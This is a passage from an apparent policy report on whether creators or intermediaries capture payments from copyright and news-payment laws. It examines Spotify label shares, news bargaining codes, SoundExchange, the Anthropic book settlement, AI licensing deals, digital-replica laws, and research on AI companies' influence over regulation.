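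Doctorow prefers unions, and points out that unionised voice actors have got companies to delete contract clauses claiming the right to train AI on their voices. This is good evidence for collective bargaining, but the actors were fighting to keep control of their voices, so it also suggests that a right is worth having if somebody can stop employers from demanding that workers hand it over. Doctorow and Giblin accept much of this in their book. They recommend time limits on copyright contracts and minimum pay for creative work, and object mainly to rights that creators can sign away.

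### The labels' shares in Spotify

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, repeats the lunch-money argument with the streaming company Spotify as its example. It writes that Spotify gave the major labels 18% of a company now worth $100 billion, and that artists rarely benefit from such arrangements.

The 18% comes from a 2008 company filing in Luxembourg, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly how many shares the major labels and Merlin bought*. Four major labels received 17% of Spotify's shares, and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, received 1%. Together they paid €8,804.40. The price was probably this low because Spotify needed copyright licences for their recordings.

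The labels never owned 18% of a $100 billion company, though. New investors diluted their stakes, and Music Business Worldwide estimates that Warner's fell from 4% to about 2% by 2018. Music Week's *6 revelations from the Spotify filing* reports that Sony held 5.7% when Spotify filed to list its shares that year, but Sony had apparently bought more shares with its own money.

Artists got some of the proceeds when labels sold their Spotify stock. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026) reports that Warner sold its whole stake for $504 million in 2018 and credited $126 million, a quarter of that, to artists' accounts. Many artists owe their label money, because the label treats an advance as a debt to recover from royalties. If an artist owed Warner $50,000 and was due $10,000 from the sale, the debt fell to $40,000 and the artist received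 no cash. Sony, which sold half its stake for $768 million, paid artists without deducting such debts.

Universal promised in 2018 to do the same, because Taylor Swift made it a condition of signing a new contract. In the first half of 2026 the company sold shares for $467 million. Music Business Worldwide estimates that artists will get about 28% of that, or $131 million, but Universal has not announced a percentage or a date.

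EFF is therefore wrong to suggest that artists got almost nothing, but the labels seem to have kept about three-quarters. Artists may also have lost income earlier, if the labels accepted shares instead of higher royalties that they would have had to split with them. Swift's clause is an exception to the lunch-money argument, because one artist whom the label badly wanted to sign won better terms for all the others, as a union might.

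### Germany and Spain

Newspaper publishers argued in the 2010s that Google profited from showing headlines and extracts of their articles, and that payment would support journalism. In 2013 Germany gave publishers a right to charge for extracts and entitled journalists to an appropriate share. The next year Google told the publishers demanding money that it would stop showing their extracts unless they let it do so for free. Axel Springer, one of Germany's largest publishers, refused permission for four of its websites for two weeks. Visits to those sites from Google searches fell by almost 40%, and Axel Springer then gave permission.

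The German publishers' collecting society spent more on legal costs than it collected, so journalists had almost nothing to share. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled the German law unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission before passing it.

Spain tried to prevent the same outcome by making the payment impossible to waive. Google closed Google News in Spain in December 2014, just before the law took effect, and didn't reopen it until 2022, after Spain had allowed publishers to negotiate individually.

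Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil, in *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020), found that the closure reduced daily visits to Spanish news sites by 8% to 14%. Susan Athey and colleagues followed individual Spanish readers and found that small publishers lost visits, while large ones saw no significant change. Readers who already know a newspaper can go straight to its site. The law was meant to help the whole press, but it hurt small publishers and may have strengthened large ones relative to them, although neither group received any money.

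### The "appropriate share" in EU law

Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive gave publishers across the EU a similar right for two years from publication. It also requires member states to give journalists and other authors "an appropriate share" of what publishers receive. Germany guarantees authors at least a third, Italy guarantees between 2% and 5%, and France leaves the figure to negotiation between publishers and journalists, who agreed on 25% at *Le Monde*. Techdirt's critical essay *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* claims that few countries bothered to implement the authors' share, which poorly describes the law in the larger countries.

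The essay's other complaint, that the sums are tiny, is stronger. Corint Media, a German collecting society for publishers, asked Google for €420 million for 2022. In 2023 it accepted €3.2 million a year as an interim payment. If 10,000 journalists shared a third of that equally, each would get about €107 a year.

French publishers did better because the competition authority supported them. Google first refused to pay and offered them the same choice it had given German publishers. In 2020 the authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith, and it later fined the company €500 million and then €250 million for breaching its obligations. Documents leaked in 2021 showed that Google had agreed to pay 121 publications $22 million a year for three years. *Le Monde* was to receive $1.3 million a year and a local paper, *La Voix de la Haute-Marne*, $13,741.

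### Australia's code and its successor

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 relied on the threat of arbitration. If the government applied the code to a platform and its negotiations with a publisher failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week and won amendments to the bill. Facebook and Google then signed more than 30 deals, though the government never formally applied the code to any platform. Rod Sims, who had led the competition regulator, valued the deals at over A$200 million a year.

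The platforms chose whom to pay. Facebook refused a deal with SBS, a public broadcaster. The code didn't require publishers to spend the money on journalism. The ABC, the larger public broadcaster, said it had hired more than 50 journalists outside the big cities. Most publishers' spending is harder to trace, and Eisenberg (2026) notes that the code and its deals lack transparency.

Meta, Facebook's owner, announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. The code could not force it to, because a platform could escape the code by removing news, as the Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* (2026) acknowledges.

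In August 2026 Parliament passed a law that removes this escape. Stan (2026) explains in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* that large platforms must pay 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue whether or not they carry news. They can reduce the bill by making deals with at least eight news businesses. A deal with a large publisher counts for 150% of its value, and one with a small or medium-sized publisher counts for 200%. No single deal can cover more than a quarter of the bill. The law applies to platforms with more than A$250 million in Australian advertising revenue, starting with the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian Taxation Office's guidance, *News bargaining incentive*.

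The government prefers deals, but the discounts mean that publishers would receive less in total from a platform that makes deals than from one that refuses to negotiate. A platform with A$1 billion in advertising revenue owes A$25 million, but it could cancel this by paying large publishers A$16.7 million or smaller ones A$12.5 million.

The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes how the government would share out any levy it collects. The news agency AAP would get 5%, and another 5% would fund grants for very small organisations. News companies would share the other 90% according to how many editorial workers they employ. Each worker at a company that is small, medium-sized or regional, or that serves a diverse community, would count as 1.2 workers.

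None of this money goes directly to journalists. A company must maintain its editorial staff numbers for the following year, so the payment could protect jobs. But a company that would have kept those journalists anyway can keep the money. UTS expects the larger companies to benefit whatever the platforms decide.

Large publishers also influenced the bill. A week before it reached Parliament, the government cut the limit for any one publisher from 25% to 17%. Nine and News Corp, two of the largest, objected that this undervalued the companies that employ the most journalists, and the government restored 25%, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). This looks like small-scale capture, since the government changed the bill in their favor within days. However, it was returning to its earlier proposal, and at about the same time it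 raised the number of deals required from six to eight, which small rural publishers welcomed.

### Canada and Meta's withdrawal

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 followed the Australian model. The parliamentary budget office had estimated that platforms would pay news businesses C$329 million a year. Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and Google negotiated an exemption in return for C$100 million a year until 2029.

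Private broadcasters can receive at most 30% of Google's money and the public broadcaster 7%, which leaves at least C$63 million for newspapers and other outlets. An independent body divides it mainly by how much journalism each company pays for. As in Australia, the companies receive the money, and the law doesn't fix a share for journalists.

Researchers at the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian university project, estimated that a year after Meta's ban, Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Almost a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Some small publishers may therefore be worse off than before the law, even with their share of Google's payments. Journalists at companies that rely less on Facebook have probably gained a little, if the money saved jobs.

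The ban was still in place in November 2026. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026) discusses an anonymous report that the Canadian government might exempt Meta without requiring it to pay for links if it brings news back. If that happened, Meta would have gained by holding out, and Google would have reason to ask for the same terms in 2029.

Platforms have won changes even when they kept negotiating. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, finds that they obtained several key amendments to both the Australian and Canadian laws. In California, lawmakers dropped a news payment bill in 2024 after Google agreed to help fund journalism. The Media Guild of the West, a journalists' union that had championed the bill, had no part in the negotiations, according to ABC News' *Google agreed to pay millions for California news*.

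### Royalties paid directly to performers

American law treats musicians on internet radio differently. In 1995 Congress gave owners of recordings a right to payment for digital performances. An internet or satellite radio station can play a recording without the label's permission if it follows certain rules and pays a rate set by a panel of government-appointed judges.

A non-profit collecting society called SoundExchange collects the money and divides it by a formula in the statute. The owner of the recording, usually a label, gets 50%, the featured performers get 45%, and funds for session musicians and backing singers get 5%. The original law relied on labels to pass on the performers' half. Congress changed this in 2002, and SoundExchange now pays featured performers directly, so a label can't keep their share to recover an old advance. Performers' representatives hold half the seats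 on SoundExchange's board.

SoundExchange distributes about $1 billion a year. Featured performers get 45% of that, or roughly $450 million before SoundExchange's costs. Their share is almost twice the 23.3% average royalty rate that the British regulator found in major labels' contracts. The two figures come from different countries and kinds of use, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the statute gives performers more than they could have negotiated.

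Artists who already had their advances have almost certainly gained. New artists may have gained less, if labels now offer them smaller ones.

The system also covers only part of the music business. Congress exempted ordinary AM and FM radio, whose owners lobbied hard against paying. Services that let listeners choose each song, such as Spotify, must negotiate with the labels instead, and performers get whatever their contracts provide. A radio service can make a private deal with a label, and the statutory split applies to that money only if the deal says so. Small stations can struggle to pay the rates. In 2016 Live365, which hosted thousands of them, closed after a cheaper royalty scheme for small webcasters expired.

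### Why the results differed

Direct payment helped performers, but it needed a payer that could not easily stop using the material. An internet music station needs recordings, but Meta could drop Canadian news, and Google could close its Spanish news service, which carried no advertising.

| | Who receives the money first | Creators' share under the law | How a platform could avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|
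| Germany, 2013 | Publishers | "Appropriate", with no figure | Show extracts only if publishers waive payment |
| Spain, 2015 | Publishers and other rights owners | No fixed share | Close the news service |
| Germany, since 2021 | Publishers | At least a third | Show only very short extracts |
| Canada, 2023 | News companies | None | Remove news |
| Australia, 2026 | News companies | None, but companies that share the levy must maintain editorial staff | Replace the levy with cheaper deals |
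| US internet radio | SoundExchange | Half, mostly paid directly | Stop playing recordings, or license them privately |

German journalists were guaranteed a share of the money, but it was worth little because the total was small. Even a large total doesn't help creators much if they have already signed away their claim to it. A ban on waiving payment protects people from pressure to give up their money, but Spain's experience shows that it can also prevent a compromise when the payer would rather leave than pay. Australia's levy avoids that problem because leaving the news business doesn't reduce the bill, but the levy would need a rule like SoundExchange's to ensure that journalists receive part of the money.

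We can't tell from these cases how often intermediaries take most of the benefit, because they aren't a random sample. Writers on copyright discuss the Statute of Anne because it came first, and Doctorow and Giblin chose examples to illustrate their argument. Successes get less attention. Britain's Public Lending Right, for instance, has paid authors directly for library loans since the 1980s, with no share for publishers.

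Estimating how common the pattern is would require listing every payment right that a group of countries created over some period, before knowing who gained, and then tracing the money from each. Confidential contracts would make the tracing difficult. The news payment laws are also closer to one long dispute than to separate tests of the pattern, because each country learned from the last and Google and Meta were the main payers under most of the laws.

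## Who has been paid in AI copyright settlements and licences

AI companies have paid for copyrighted work by settling lawsuits over past copying and by buying licences. Payments from the largest settlement are easier to trace than licence payments, because a judge had to approve the settlement and the lawyers had to account for the money in public. Most licences are private contracts that a publisher, record label or website signs on behalf of thousands of people.

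### What Anthropic settled

In August 2024 three American writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copying their books. Court documents showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from two pirate websites, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. It had also bought and scanned millions of others. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use, an American legal exception that allows some copying without permission, covered training a model on lawfully acquired books but not downloading and keeping pirated copies.

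Alsup then let the three writers sue over the piracy on behalf of everyone who owned rights in a qualifying book. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work without proof of loss, so the possible damages for the 482,460 qualifying books were between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion.

The settlement payment is for piracy, so it is a poor guide to what a right to payment for training would be worth. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have trained on the same books if it had bought one copy of each. At an assumed $20 a copy, the books would have cost $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement. For each book, the author would have earned the usual royalty on one new copy, or nothing if Anthropic bought it second-hand.

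Rights owners gave up only their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). They can still sue over anything Anthropic's models produce and over its later conduct. The company got no licence for future training and must destroy the pirated files, which it said it had not used to train any commercially released model.

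### From the fund to the author

A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and was registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. American authors own their copyright whether or not they register it, but they need timely registration to claim the fixed awards that made this lawsuit so dangerous. Foreign authors are less likely to have registered.

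After the March 2026 deadline, the lawyers reported claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 books, or 91.3%. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the usual rate in such cases at around 10%. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), which the writers' lawyers filed in September, gives a final count of 449,731.

Those lawyers were the first intermediaries to be paid from the fund. In late 2025 Kluwer Copyright Blog reported that they were seeking up to 25%, or $375 million. The Authors Guild says the lawyers first requested 20%, which they later lowered to 12.5%. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who approved the settlement in July 2026, cut the fee to $101.6 million, about 6.8% of the fund, and held back a tenth of that fee until the lawyers account for the payments. Her decision leaves about $608 more for each claimed book than a 25% fee would have. Several other law firms have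 appealed because she left them out of the fee award, but their appeals don't delay the money for authors.

By September Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion, or 70% of the settlement. With interest, and after deductions for fees, expenses and a reserve, about $991 million was ready to distribute. Split across 449,731 books, that gave a first payment of $2,203.56 per book, which the administrator began sending out in late November. The remaining money should bring the total to about $3,136 per book, before further interest. Because Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, it must pay the last $450 million within 30 days of the listing instead of by September 2027.

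By default, payments for books from trade publishers and university presses are split equally between author and publisher, so a trade author would receive about $1,575. Co-authors share the authors' half, so three scholars who wrote a university press book together would get about $525 each, while the press would get $1,575. Authors who published their own books, or whose rights have returned to them, receive the full amount. Textbooks have no default split, so the shares depend on the contract, and a court-appointed official settles disputes.

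The 50/50 split reflects a common clause in publishing contracts under which author and publisher share any money recovered from a copyright lawsuit. It gives authors a larger share than royalties, which are typically about 25% of what a publisher receives for an e-book and less for a paperback. But many authors resent it. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* calls publishers the big winners and points to Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list. Bloomsbury's half, at $1,500 per title, comes to $21 million. Its authors would get about the same total, divided into thousands of small payments.

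It is too early to say what share of the fund will go to authors. The claim rate counts a book as claimed even if only its publisher filed. In late 2025 the administrator had contact details for 97% of the publishers but only 66% of the authors. An author who didn't file can still be paid if the publisher's claim names them. But anyone the administrator can't reach forfeits their share, according to the settlement's guidance as quoted by a commenter on Writer Beware.

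Authors who get paid are almost certainly better off. The administrator pays them directly, so a publisher can't keep the money to recover an old advance. Publishers also have little reason to offer less for future books because of one unexpected payment.

The publishers' half looks much more like a rights transfer than capture. When an author grants a publisher exclusive rights in return for royalties, the publisher becomes a legal owner of those rights and the author remains a beneficial owner. Alsup included both kinds of owner in the lawsuit. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, nobody had asked for the exact definition of the group that he used.

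### Authors who got nothing

Some authors lost money under the registration rule because their publishers had not registered their books. One novelist complained that a publisher had failed to register three of her books and would still collect half the money for the two it did register. At $3,150 a book, she and the publisher would each receive $3,150 for those two, but she would lose her $4,725 share for the other three.

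Macmillan, one of the largest American publishers, has offered to fully compensate its authors for awards they lost because it failed to register their copyrights. The Authors Guild has urged other publishers to do the same. Authors with other publishers may be able to sue if their contract required the publisher to register the book in their name, but a lawsuit over $1,575 is rarely worth the cost.

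The court also considered 54 objections and comments. Martínez-Olguín told authors whose books were missing from the list that the settlement leaves their claims untouched. But an author whose book wasn't registered in time can't get a fixed award and would have to prove an actual loss, which may be no more than the royalty on one copy.

Others objected that $3,000 was far below the $150,000 maximum. The judge replied that it was four times the $750 minimum, which is also the most common award in copyright cases, and that a trial might have left authors with nothing. An award won at trial could also have been challenged, because courts have repeatedly questioned whether enormous combined awards are constitutional. These risks gave ordinary authors good reason to accept. Writers and publishers willing to take more risk could leave the settlement before the deadline, and about 100 of them have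 since sued separately.

### What reaches individuals from licences

AI companies and rights owners had signed about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). Very few of these deals have public terms for the people who made the work. The table shows how much those people get from each $100 that an intermediary receives or a settlement pays out.

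| Payment | Creators' share of each $100 | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Symphonic's licences for independent music | $80 | Published terms |
| Anthropic settlement, trade book under contract | $50 | Published default, after legal fees |
| HarperCollins' licence for older non-fiction | $50 | Offers that authors made public |
| *Le Monde*'s AI licences | $25, shared among journalists | Company statements |
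| Shutterstock's image collections | No clear public figure | The company says it pays contributors |
| Universal's and Warner's licences for AI music | Secret | Session musicians allege in court that they received nothing |
| Reddit's sale of access to posts | $0 | Company filings and user terms |

Artists can receive a high percentage of licensing revenue and still earn little. Symphonic, which distributes recordings for independent musicians and labels, licensed music from those who agreed to take part to Sonilo, a start-up that generates soundtracks, in November 2026. The terms of that deal are secret, but Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) describes Symphonic's standard programme. Artists get 80% of the net revenue, with no guaranteed minimum. If an AI company paid $1 million for recordings by 10,000 artists, an equal split would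 give each artist $80. Artists must also include everything in their account, and they can't remove their music from a model already trained on it.

Musicians on the major labels know much less about their share. Universal, Warner and Sony sued Suno and Udio, whose systems generate songs, in June 2024. Suno admitted in court filings that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. Sony's lawsuits are still going, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). Universal lets its artists choose whether AI companies can train on their work.

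That choice may not help the session musicians who play on other people's records. In June 2026 their union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Universal and Warner for licensing its members' recordings to AI companies without paying or crediting them. The labels asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the union's existing contract doesn't cover payment for AI. If they are right, the contract gives session musicians no claim to the AI licensing money. By contrast, the law behind SoundExchange sets aside a share of internet radio royalties for them.

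Songwriter Tiffany Red, who wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while signed to Universal, asked Planet Money what percentage of a settlement would reach her if an AI company had used the song. She cannot find out without an itemised list of the songs used and the money paid.

Book publishers' practices vary a good deal. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors $2,500 per book for permission to use the book for AI training for three years, and the publisher would receive the same amount. Authors could refuse. The $2,500 is more than an author's half of the per-book payment in the Anthropic settlement, although the settlement covers piracy rather than a permitted use.

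Academic authors have had less choice. Taylor & Francis, one of the largest academic publishers, expected to earn about $75 million from AI deals in 2024, and some of its authors complained that nobody had consulted them. It pays authors the royalties set in their contracts, but journal article authors usually get none, so they are unlikely to share in such a deal. A university can be both a publisher seeking these deals and an employer of academic authors. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's own publishing operations among those hoping to sell access for training, and treats the people who write the work as a separate group with their own interests.

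News publishers have signed some of the largest AI licensing deals. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over several years. Publishers seldom announce a fixed share for journalists. The best-known exception is *Le Monde*, which gives its journalists 25% of its AI income, the same share they receive of Google's payments for news. Staff journalists in Britain and the United States generally don't own the copyright in their articles, so they can't negotiate licence fees of their own. They may still benefit if the money protects their jobs.

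Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, set up a fund in 2022 to pay people whose pictures are in the collections it licenses to AI companies. The company earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023. Photographers can see their own payments but can't easily work out how much of the $104 million went to photographers as a group.

Reddit licenses its users' posts to AI companies and pays the users nothing. Before its shares went on sale in 2024, it disclosed that its licensing contracts were worth $203 million over two to three years, with at least $66.4 million due in 2024. About 73 million people used the site each day, so dividing the $66.4 million equally would have given each of them 91 cents. If only one in a hundred wrote anything worth licensing, and only they were paid, each would have received about $91. Users keep the copyright in their posts, but they agree when they join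 that Reddit may license the posts to others. In return they get a free service, which they already had before the AI deals.

### Authors and owners in the law

American and European law mostly leaves these divisions to contracts. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) sorts by theme 835 passages from 40 laws, bills, court decisions and policy documents, dated 2019 to 2026 and mainly from the United States, the EU and Britain. The American and European documents mainly offer procedures, including opt-outs, disclosure and lawsuits. None gives authors a general right to be credited when a company trains on their work.

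Kochetkov chose the documents and classified the passages without a second person to check the results, so the percentages for each theme are weak evidence. The finding that the documents contain no right to credit is firmer, because anyone can read them and look for one.

Many proposals also specifically help copyright owners, but Kochetkov points out that many working authors have signed their copyright over to a publisher, label or studio. The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let owners demand records showing whether an AI company had used their work. Kochetkov's objection is weaker for authors who still earn royalties than for people who sold their work for a flat fee, because the bill also covers "beneficial" owners, and American law counts authors who earn royalties among them.

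### Large rights owners and small AI companies

Most reported deals are between large rights owners and large AI developers, according to the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible changes to British copyright law. It counted about 14 major deals in 2024 in which the seller had a British parent company. The buyers were just four AI companies, all American. The government often couldn't tell whether the deals paid freelancers or the small businesses that work for large rights owners.

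The cost of negotiating would explain much of this even if nobody had lobbied. If lawyers charge $100,000 to negotiate a licence, that is $5 a book for a publisher with 20,000 books, but far more than the licence is worth to a writer with one. Negotiating costs also give AI companies a reason to deal with a few large sellers.

Small AI companies have less money to cover licensing costs. If the News Corp deal lasts five years, as reports suggested, it costs OpenAI about $50 million a year, which is more than most start-ups earn. Small companies also have to buy training material that older companies often took for free. Many leading models were trained on material collected before any licensing or disclosure rules existed, so a strict licensing rule that applied only to new training would charge newcomers for something incumbents already have.

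Suno built its product before making deals with record labels, and settled with Warner only in November 2025. One of its investors said he "probably wouldn't have invested in it" if it had started with label deals, because the company needed to build its product without constraints. In February 2026 its chief executive announced that it had passed two million paying subscribers. A competitor starting today would find it harder to do the same.

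Reddit's change of policy had a similar effect. Reddit used to let automated programs collect posts, but it now requires permission and has taken action against companies that collect them without a deal. OpenAI and Google have deals, but a start-up may not be able to afford one.

These problems don't affect every small company equally. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for a particular task needs far less data than one building a general model. Sonilo had raised only $11 million when it licensed Symphonic's music, and the search company Perplexity has a deal covering more than 200 local newspapers. According to the British assessment, worldwide spending on training data was about 1% of investment in AI in 2024, well below the cost of staff and computing. That share is low partly because companies don't pay for most of the data they use, so it could rise sharply if the law required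 a licence for all of it.

The fair-use ruling in Anthropic's favour helps small companies more than any licence does. If training on purchased books is lawful, a start-up can build a collection by buying one copy of each book. But other American courts may disagree, and a judge in Delaware has already rejected the fair-use defence of a company that used legal summaries to train a competing research tool.

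### Collective licences

A collective licence lets a company pay one organisation for many owners' work, which could reduce negotiating costs and the advantage of large sellers. Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) makes this case from the history of music, where such organisations began in the nineteenth century because composers couldn't deal with every concert hall. The Center sells collective licences, so it has a stake in this argument.

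In Britain, three organisations are creating a licence for AI. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) would sell it, Publishers' Licensing Services represents publishers, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society represents writers. Serena Dederding of the CLA told a UK Parliament committee that many creators can't yet reach a market dominated by large developers and publishers. The licence would cover text used for training, for adapting finished models and for systems that look up documents while they answer. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* reports that publishers can now opt in. Kochetkov describes the scheme as still under development in 2026.

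The CLA's existing licences pay writers their share through their own society rather than through their publishers. If the AI licence works the same way, authors would be paid even if their publisher has a poor record of passing on money.

The scheme is voluntary, however, and the CLA says it is meant to work alongside publishers' direct deals. Publishers with the most valuable books may sell those themselves and leave the rest to the collective licence, which would make it less attractive to buyers. The licence will probably be cheap because AI companies don't have to buy it. They can also train in the United States, where they argue that they don't need permission.

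Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, doubts that collective licensing can work for generative AI on a large scale. In *Generative AI*, a conference talk, Samuelson (2025) considered it as a possible compromise between the two sides. Her main objections come from an earlier law review article, which Stephens summarises critically in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*. She argues that the licence would have to be extremely broad because AI companies use every kind of content, that it is unclear whether they should pay once or each time they reuse a work, and that the scheme would be difficult and expensive to run. A ProMarket article argues similarly that licensing can't supply the trillions of words the leading models learn from.

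These objections are strongest against a licence for the whole internet. If an AI company paid $600 million a year, dividing it among a billion works would give 60 cents each, and delivering each payment could easily cost more than that. Dividing it among 500,000 books would give $1,200 each. In the Anthropic settlement, an administrator found the owners of several hundred thousand registered books, though the search cost millions of dollars and was much more successful at finding publishers than authors. The British licence avoids some of the difficulty because it covers only published text, but it does nothing for people whose posts or amateur photographs are in the training data.

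### Proposals for a guaranteed share

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to encourage voluntary collective licences and require AI companies to disclose what they train on. If a company didn't disclose enough, courts would presume it had infringed copyright unless it proved otherwise, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). This presumption would matter most to individuals, who rarely have evidence that their work was used. The British government cites a survey of artists in which 22% said an AI company had used their work and 63% were unsure.

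Parliament opposed a worldwide training licence in return for a flat payment, but it asked for a way to pay for past use. In an accompanying statement, the member who drafted the report suggested an immediate fee of 5 to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, which would be $500 million to $700 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. The resolution isn't binding, and the suggested percentage doesn't determine how authors and publishers would divide the money.

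Because the fee would rise with turnover, it wouldn't give large companies an advantage in compliance costs. It could still hurt a start-up that had revenue but no profit.

Two other proposals directly address how the money is divided. Kochetkov proposes that collecting societies license all works unless their owners opt out, with a fixed share of the proceeds reserved for authors. *Copyright and AI in the UK opting-in or opting-out?* proposes giving authors, artists and performers a right to a share of whatever intermediaries negotiate with AI companies. This right would be worth most if they could not sign it away, and authors with books already under contract would gain the most from it.

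The British government has decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now because it found too little evidence, according to LexBlog. India is considering a licence set by law, under which copyright owners would be paid but could not refuse the use of their work.

### Limits on signing away a voice

An AI system can learn to imitate a singer's voice from a recording, and copyright generally protects the recording but not the voice. Some American states have responded by creating rights over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance. Whether the person keeps these rights depends on the law's rules on contracts.

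Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as property, which they can freely license or sign over to someone else. The act also lets a record company with an exclusive contract sue on its artist's behalf. This helps musicians who can't afford a lawsuit, but a label could require new artists to hand over their voice rights, much as Doctorow and Giblin describe labels doing with sampling.

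The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in 2025, would prevent living people from transferring their replica rights outright. They could still license them, but each licence could last no more than ten years and would need a signed agreement that reasonably describes the intended uses. A label could still require a ten-year licence in every contract, but an artist who became famous during that time could ask for better terms in the next one.

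Since January 2025, California has restricted contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica of a person in place of work they would otherwise have done. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the uses specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. This prevents companies from hiding a broad permission in a standard form. It doesn't guarantee a minimum payment, so an actor with a lawyer and no other offers may still have to accept whatever the company will pay.

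Britain does not yet have a separate right over a person's likeness or digital replicas. The government is considering one and is watching the American laws, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*.

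## Interviews, lobbying records and documents on how AI rules are made

Contracts and court records can show who received money under a law, but not who shaped it. To study influence over AI policy, researchers have interviewed experts and analysed news reports, Senate hearings and comments sent to government agencies. American companies must also report what they spend on federal lobbying, so part of their spending on influence is public.

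### What policy experts described

Kevin Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the EU and Britain. Wei showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| How companies influence policy | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from an interviewee |
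|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the United States an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence over universities | 10 | Supplying computing power that researchers can't get elsewhere |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about OpenAI's earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians' wish to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |

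Experts also named media influence in seven interviews. Because Wei supplied the list of methods, the counts are better evidence of which methods experts recognised than of how much each changes policy.

A company can set the agenda without asking an official for anything. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safety measures it will take as its models improve. Lawmakers looking for a template may start from such a policy because it already exists. Wei and colleagues note that this isn't always harmful, since a voluntary policy can be a good one.

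### Weak rules and strict rules

Most interviewees worried that companies would face weak regulation or none. For example, a law might exempt particular companies, or put duties on businesses that use a general-purpose model but none on the company that built it. The interviewees also worried about skewed rules, which pursue some public goals and neglect others.

Large AI companies are more often accused of wanting strict rules to keep rivals out than of wanting weak rules, which spare them costs and leave the public with more of the risk. Only three interviewees discussed using regulation against competitors, and two of them were sceptical. One said AI developers had no reason to keep rivals out yet, because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. The other said legal barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

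The first argument is out of date, because AI companies now earn billions. The second still applies somewhat, but only to companies that want to train the largest models. A start-up that adapts an existing model doesn't face that cost, so a new legal cost could matter a great deal to it.

A former congressional staffer said a large company may want the law to require exactly what it already does. Such a law costs the company almost nothing and forces its competitors to catch up. It could therefore be expensive for a newcomer yet too weak to make the leading company any safer.

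Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, legal certainty and preventing harm. This disagreement about what the public interest is makes capture harder to establish. The interviews took place before California passed SB 53, so they can't show how companies behaved once a state was close to regulating them.

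### News coverage

Birhane and colleagues took 75 of their 100 news articles from Reuters, all published around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. They drew the other 25 at random from articles they had already collected as relevant to capture.

Of the 249 instances counted, the largest group involved attempts to shape public debate or research, such as hyping a product or playing down its risks. The next largest group involved breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

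Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of those from Reuters. Lobbyists do most of their work in private, while a copyright lawsuit or a speech at a summit is easy to report, so the Reuters figure does not mean that lobbying is rare. Both figures measure news coverage and cannot show whether any of this conduct changed a rule.

### Senate hearings

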